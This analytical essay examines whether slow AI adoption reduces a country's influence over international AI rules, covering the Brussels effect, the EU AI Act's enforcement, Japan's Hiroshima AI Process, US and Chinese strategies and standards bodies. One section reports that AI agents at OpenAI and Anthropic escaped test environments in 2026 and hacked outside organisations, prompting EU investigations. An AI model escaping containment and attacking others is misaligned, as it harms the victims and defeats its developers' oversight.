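The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to shape rules worldwide through the size of its market, without coercion or diplomacy. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* illustrates its two forms with the EU's privacy rules. The de facto effect occurs when companies follow EU rules outside the EU too. For example, many websites ask visitors everywhere for consent to cookies because a single process is simpler than a separate one for Europeans. The de jure effect occurs when other countries pass similar laws, partly because multinational companies that already follow the EU's rules don't want conflicting ones.

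*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) sets out the conditions in Bradford's theory. The EU needs a large market, regulators who can enforce the rules and a preference for strict ones. Companies must also be unable to move their business elsewhere easily and find it expensive to make a separate version for Europe.

Slower adoption can leave the EU's influence over an AI developer unchanged until the developer's profit there no longer covers the cost of following EU rules. Suppose a hypothetical developer makes a profit of €400 million a year in the EU before compliance costs. Following the rules worldwide would cost €200 million a year, and making a separate European version would cost €250 million, so the developer follows them worldwide. If Europeans used a quarter less AI and the profit fell to €300 million, it would make the same choice. If the profit fell below €200 million,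 it would leave the EU, which would then have no influence over it.

The cost of a separate version matters just as much. If it fell to €100 million, the developer would make one for Europe and users elsewhere would gain nothing. For AI, this cost depends on the rule. A company can easily label chatbot answers only in Europe, but training a separate model for Europe is expensive, so a rule about testing models for dangerous abilities is more likely to benefit people elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted both forms of the effect for parts of the EU's planned AI rules.

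Developers can also keep a product out of the EU. In 2024, Meta did so with its Llama models that handle both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation there.

Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the success of the privacy rules, partly because AI's risks are more uncertain and its market may be less concentrated than that of internet platforms. The concentration argument is weaker for frontier models, which only a handful of companies build. Crum instead expects "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different rules, watch one another's results and copy what works.

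### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

A law can bind foreign companies even if no other country copies it, so Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats this reach as a separate kind of Brussels effect. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is located. It also covers foreign companies whose AI produces output for use in the EU. The Act would apply, for example, to a firm in Osaka that used AI to rank job applicants for its Munich office.

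The number of Europeans who use a model affects neither the EU AI Act's legal reach nor the size of its fines. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's sales pace in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. European use matters because it gives a company a reason to stay in the market and risk those fines. If the EU supplied a tenth of Anthropic's sales, leaving would cost it nearly $7 billion a year in revenue, probably far more than it would spend on extra testing and paperwork.

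The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can ask for information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers when discussions aren't enough. Most of the developers concerned have also signed a code of practice for meeting their duties under the Act.

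The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The EU therefore has some authority over the risks from these models even though it hosts no leading developer.

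It is less clear whether the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has enough staff to use that authority. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people in the office work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office.

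### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big test concerns the AI agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies then voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

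*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and both companies were running tests. But the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real organisations. The companies could argue that the phrase means deliberate trials outside a laboratory, not accidental escapes. The exemption would also be harder to claim for any model already on sale at the time. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission might treat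 the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

If the exemption covers these tests, the EU has little say over one of the most dangerous stages of frontier development, however large its market is. If it doesn't, and the Commission makes the companies contain their agents better, people in Japan and Brazil will be safer too. That would be negative leakage, since a rule in one place would lower risk elsewhere, but it would result from the law rather than from Europe's slower adoption.

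### Delays to the AI Act

The EU has postponed much of the rest of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that made the change, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus also eases some duties for certain businesses but adds to the list of banned practices. Lawfare noted while the law was still under negotiation that delaying the high-risk rules does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

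The delay is the clearest sign that a government can lose influence by adopting AI slowly. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* attributes Europe's move towards lighter rules partly to a desire for more innovation. A government that thinks it is falling behind may weaken its own rules before any foreign company refuses to follow them.

American pressure also contributed. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that their proposed changes did not go far enough, and made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further digital reforms. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. Such threats work because the United States is a large market for European exports, so they would probably work just as well if Europeans used AI more.

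### Who has copied the AI Act

*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, found few imitators of the EU's AI rules. The table adds Vietnam, based on Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's First Standalone AI Law*.

| Country | Response to the EU's approach |
|---|---|
| Norway | Is incorporating the Act into its own law |
| Vietnam | Has had a law with similar risk categories since March 2026 |
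| Peru | Has AI laws that resemble the Act, but weak oversight |
| Brazil | Its Senate approved a risk-based bill in late 2024, with some rules weakened |
| South Korea | Uses the EU's ideas of risk and transparency, without mandatory outside audits |
| Switzerland | Rejected a similar law in favour of targeted changes |
| UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand | Prefer voluntary frameworks, guidance or existing laws |

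Canada drafted a law similar to the EU AI Act, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Colorado adopted an AI law that American lawyers have described as influenced by the EU, according to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*. China has largely developed its rules independently of the EU.

South Korea borrowed the EU's general ideas but not its penalties. South Korea's highest fine is ₩30 million, or about €21,000, while the EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is at least 700 times higher. This selective borrowing fits Crum's account better than Bradford's.

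Evidence from companies is also mixed. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) covers 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% referred to the Act, and 47% of that group had their headquarters outside the EU. These percentages imply that about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, were based outside the EU and had a framework that referred to the Act.

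Hajdari describes those 96 companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but some may have had one, because the Act binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU or whose AI output is used there. Mentioning a law in a company report also doesn't mean that the company changed its products. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

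Europe's adoption rate doesn't seem to explain any of these countries' choices. Norway uses AI heavily and is adopting the Act because of its close legal ties to the EU. Singapore uses AI even more and has chosen a lighter approach. CEPA attributes the lack of imitators to the Act's complexity, its upfront costs and other governments' belief that AI will bring more benefits than risks.

### Japan and the Hiroshima AI Process

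Japan has a smaller market than the EU and no frontier developer, so its main source of influence has been diplomacy. It used its 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, to start the Hiroshima AI Process. This produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as assessing risks before release, reporting incidents and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

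The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework in which organisations answer questions about how they assess risks, protect their systems and deal with incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, so customers, researchers and competitors can compare them.

Under the OECD's rules, organisations can take part in the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework if their home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has signed up to the OECD's AI principles. China meets none of these conditions, so its developers are excluded. The first 19 companies' reports appeared in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon among the companies that reported in 2025, alongside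 Japanese companies such as Hitachi and the smaller ABEJA. Amazon's report ran to 23 pages, Hitachi's to 18 and ABEJA's to 10.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 25 reports in 2025 and 31 between June and September 2026. The increase came after the OECD had simplified the form and opened it to a wider range of companies, so some of the newer reports may come from businesses that use advanced models but don't build them.

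It is much harder to tell whether the process has changed what developers do. The Japanese ministry says participants reported benefits inside their organisations. But the companies chose to take part, and the ministry has an interest in the project's success. A company could also describe safety tests it was already running. To show an effect, researchers would need evidence that companies adopted new safeguards because of the code, or that participants improved faster than similar companies that stayed out. The 2026 version combines tick-box answers with written descriptions, so researchers may eventually be able to track the same company from year to year.

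The code probably improves documentation and shared vocabulary more than it directly improves safety, because a company that ignores it faces no fine. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the Commission, which suggests that the lack of a penalty is important.

The process is still an impressive example of diplomatic influence by a country with low adoption. When Japan's communications ministry surveyed people a few months after the G7 agreed on the code, only 9.1% of Japanese people aged 20 to 69 had ever used generative AI, compared with 46.3% of Americans. In May 2024, Japan launched a wider group of supporters with 49 countries and regions, including the G7 members.

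Luck helped Japan, because the G7 presidency rotates and Japan held it in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Japan still had to find a proposal that both the United States and the EU could accept, and they accepted a voluntary code partly because it required so little. Japan's success therefore shows that a slow adopter can lead countries to an agreement, but it doesn't show that one could get them to accept demanding rules.

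### American exports and Chinese institutions

The United States and China are trying to shape global AI in ways that depend little on how much their own citizens use it. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) compares the plans the two countries published three days apart in July 2025.

The American plan aims to export the country's "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American alliance. It criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome rules and for being open to Chinese influence. If a foreign government buys American chips, cloud services and models together, it also accepts many American decisions about how they work. This requires no treaty, and the American government can attach conditions to the sale.

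China presented its plan as a global one. In it, China offers to share technology with other countries, supports cooperation through the United Nations and proposes that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, take a leading role in setting standards. Governments hold the votes at the ITU, whereas companies, researchers and civil society groups play a larger part in many other technical bodies. At the same conference, China proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai.

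Mok sees both plans as bids for leadership, even though China emphasises sharing. The American approach can work faster, because a country that installs American products follows their technical standards immediately. It is also more fragile, because buyers have seen Washington suspend access to models overnight. China's approach could give it more influence over countries that can't afford American systems, but a new organisation matters only if governments join it and companies follow its decisions.

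Both routes leave slower adopters some influence, because each of the two powers needs other countries as customers or members. A country that has not yet bought much AI can still bargain over whose systems to buy. Kamath and Teevan argue in *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’* that the EU should respond by developing open protocols and standards with partners such as Japan, India and Brazil.

### Standards bodies and safety institutes

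Laws often leave the technical details to standards. A law might require a system to be "robust", while a standard specifies the tests it must pass. The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the two largest general standards organisations run jointly.

Each participating country has one vote there, whatever its population or adoption rate. A draft standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. To start a new project, a country needs at least five members to promise experts. A country therefore gains influence by sending people who can write a good draft, attend meetings for years and persuade others to join.

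Countries' leadership roles on the committee don't closely match their adoption or market size. An American organisation runs the secretariat, which gives the United States some control over the schedule. In the committee's early years, a Japanese expert led the working group on uses of AI, an expert from Ireland led the one on trustworthiness, and a Chinese expert led the one on computing methods. These posts are only a rough sign of influence, because chairs must stay neutral and members can reject a country's proposals however many it submits.

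Low use of AI could eventually weaken a country's influence over international rules. Engineers who have watched an AI system fail in a hospital know which tests a standard should include, and a country with few such systems will have fewer of these engineers. But a standards delegation needs perhaps a few dozen people, and Japanese companies like NTT and Hitachi can supply them even if most Japanese offices hardly use AI.

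Expertise matters to the EU as well. Lawfare reports that the proposed delay to the high-risk rules depended on whether technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready. Even with a market of 450 million people, the EU couldn't easily enforce the rules before their details were finished.

Experts can also shape common methods through government AI safety institutes. The institutes' international network began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Japan was a founding member, but the United Arab Emirates, which uses generative AI more than any other country, was not. Members have tested models together, including to check whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. Testing in Japanese requires skilled Japanese speakers, and a developer in California may have few.

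The network can't compel developers to do anything, so its influence depends on developers and governments using the tests it produces. In late 2025 its members dropped the word "safety" from its name and began to describe its work as measurement and evaluation.

### Does influence follow use?

Influence over international AI rules doesn't seem to follow use. If it did, the UAE and Singapore would have the most, and Japan would have had very little in 2023. Singapore has more influence than its size would suggest, but its testing expertise and good relations with both the US and China may explain that at least as well as its adoption rate does. Access to Anthropic's Mythos models didn't follow use either, since Japan's government got it about three months before the EU's cybersecurity agency did.

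Comparing countries is a weak test of whether adoption brings influence, because rich countries with many engineers tend to have both more users and more influence. Following one country over time avoids part of this problem. The share of Japanese people who had ever used generative AI rose more than fivefold between the ministry's surveys of early 2024 and early 2026, but the country's most important initiative came before that rise. This suggests that influence doesn't require wide use. It doesn't rule out that wide use helps, because Japan no longer held the G7 presidency when its adoption grew.

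Adoption may also take many years to affect influence. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. In 2023, Japan's diplomats drew on a reputation the country had built over decades. If low use in the 2020s leaves Japan with fewer specialists and a smaller AI market, the effect on international rules might not appear until the 2030s.

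A country loses influence through slow adoption when foreign companies or governments act differently than they would have if it had used more AI. For the EU, a warning sign would be developers withholding important models because European sales no longer justified the cost of compliance. For Japan, it would be other countries rejecting its proposals because its experts lacked practical experience. Failing to get its way because it faces a larger power wouldn't count, since the country might have failed with high adoption too.

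Slower adopters stand to lose more influence over standards that are set without a formal vote. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI systems to connect to databases and other software. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and many software companies followed. It spread without a treaty or a standards committee vote because it was useful and the largest developers supported it.

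Early users can report problems with such a protocol and suggest changes while it is still being developed. Once thousands of products rely on it, changing it becomes expensive. A Japanese insurer that connects its claims records to an AI agent in 2030 may have to work with choices that programmers elsewhere made years earlier, perhaps without considering how Japanese companies keep records.
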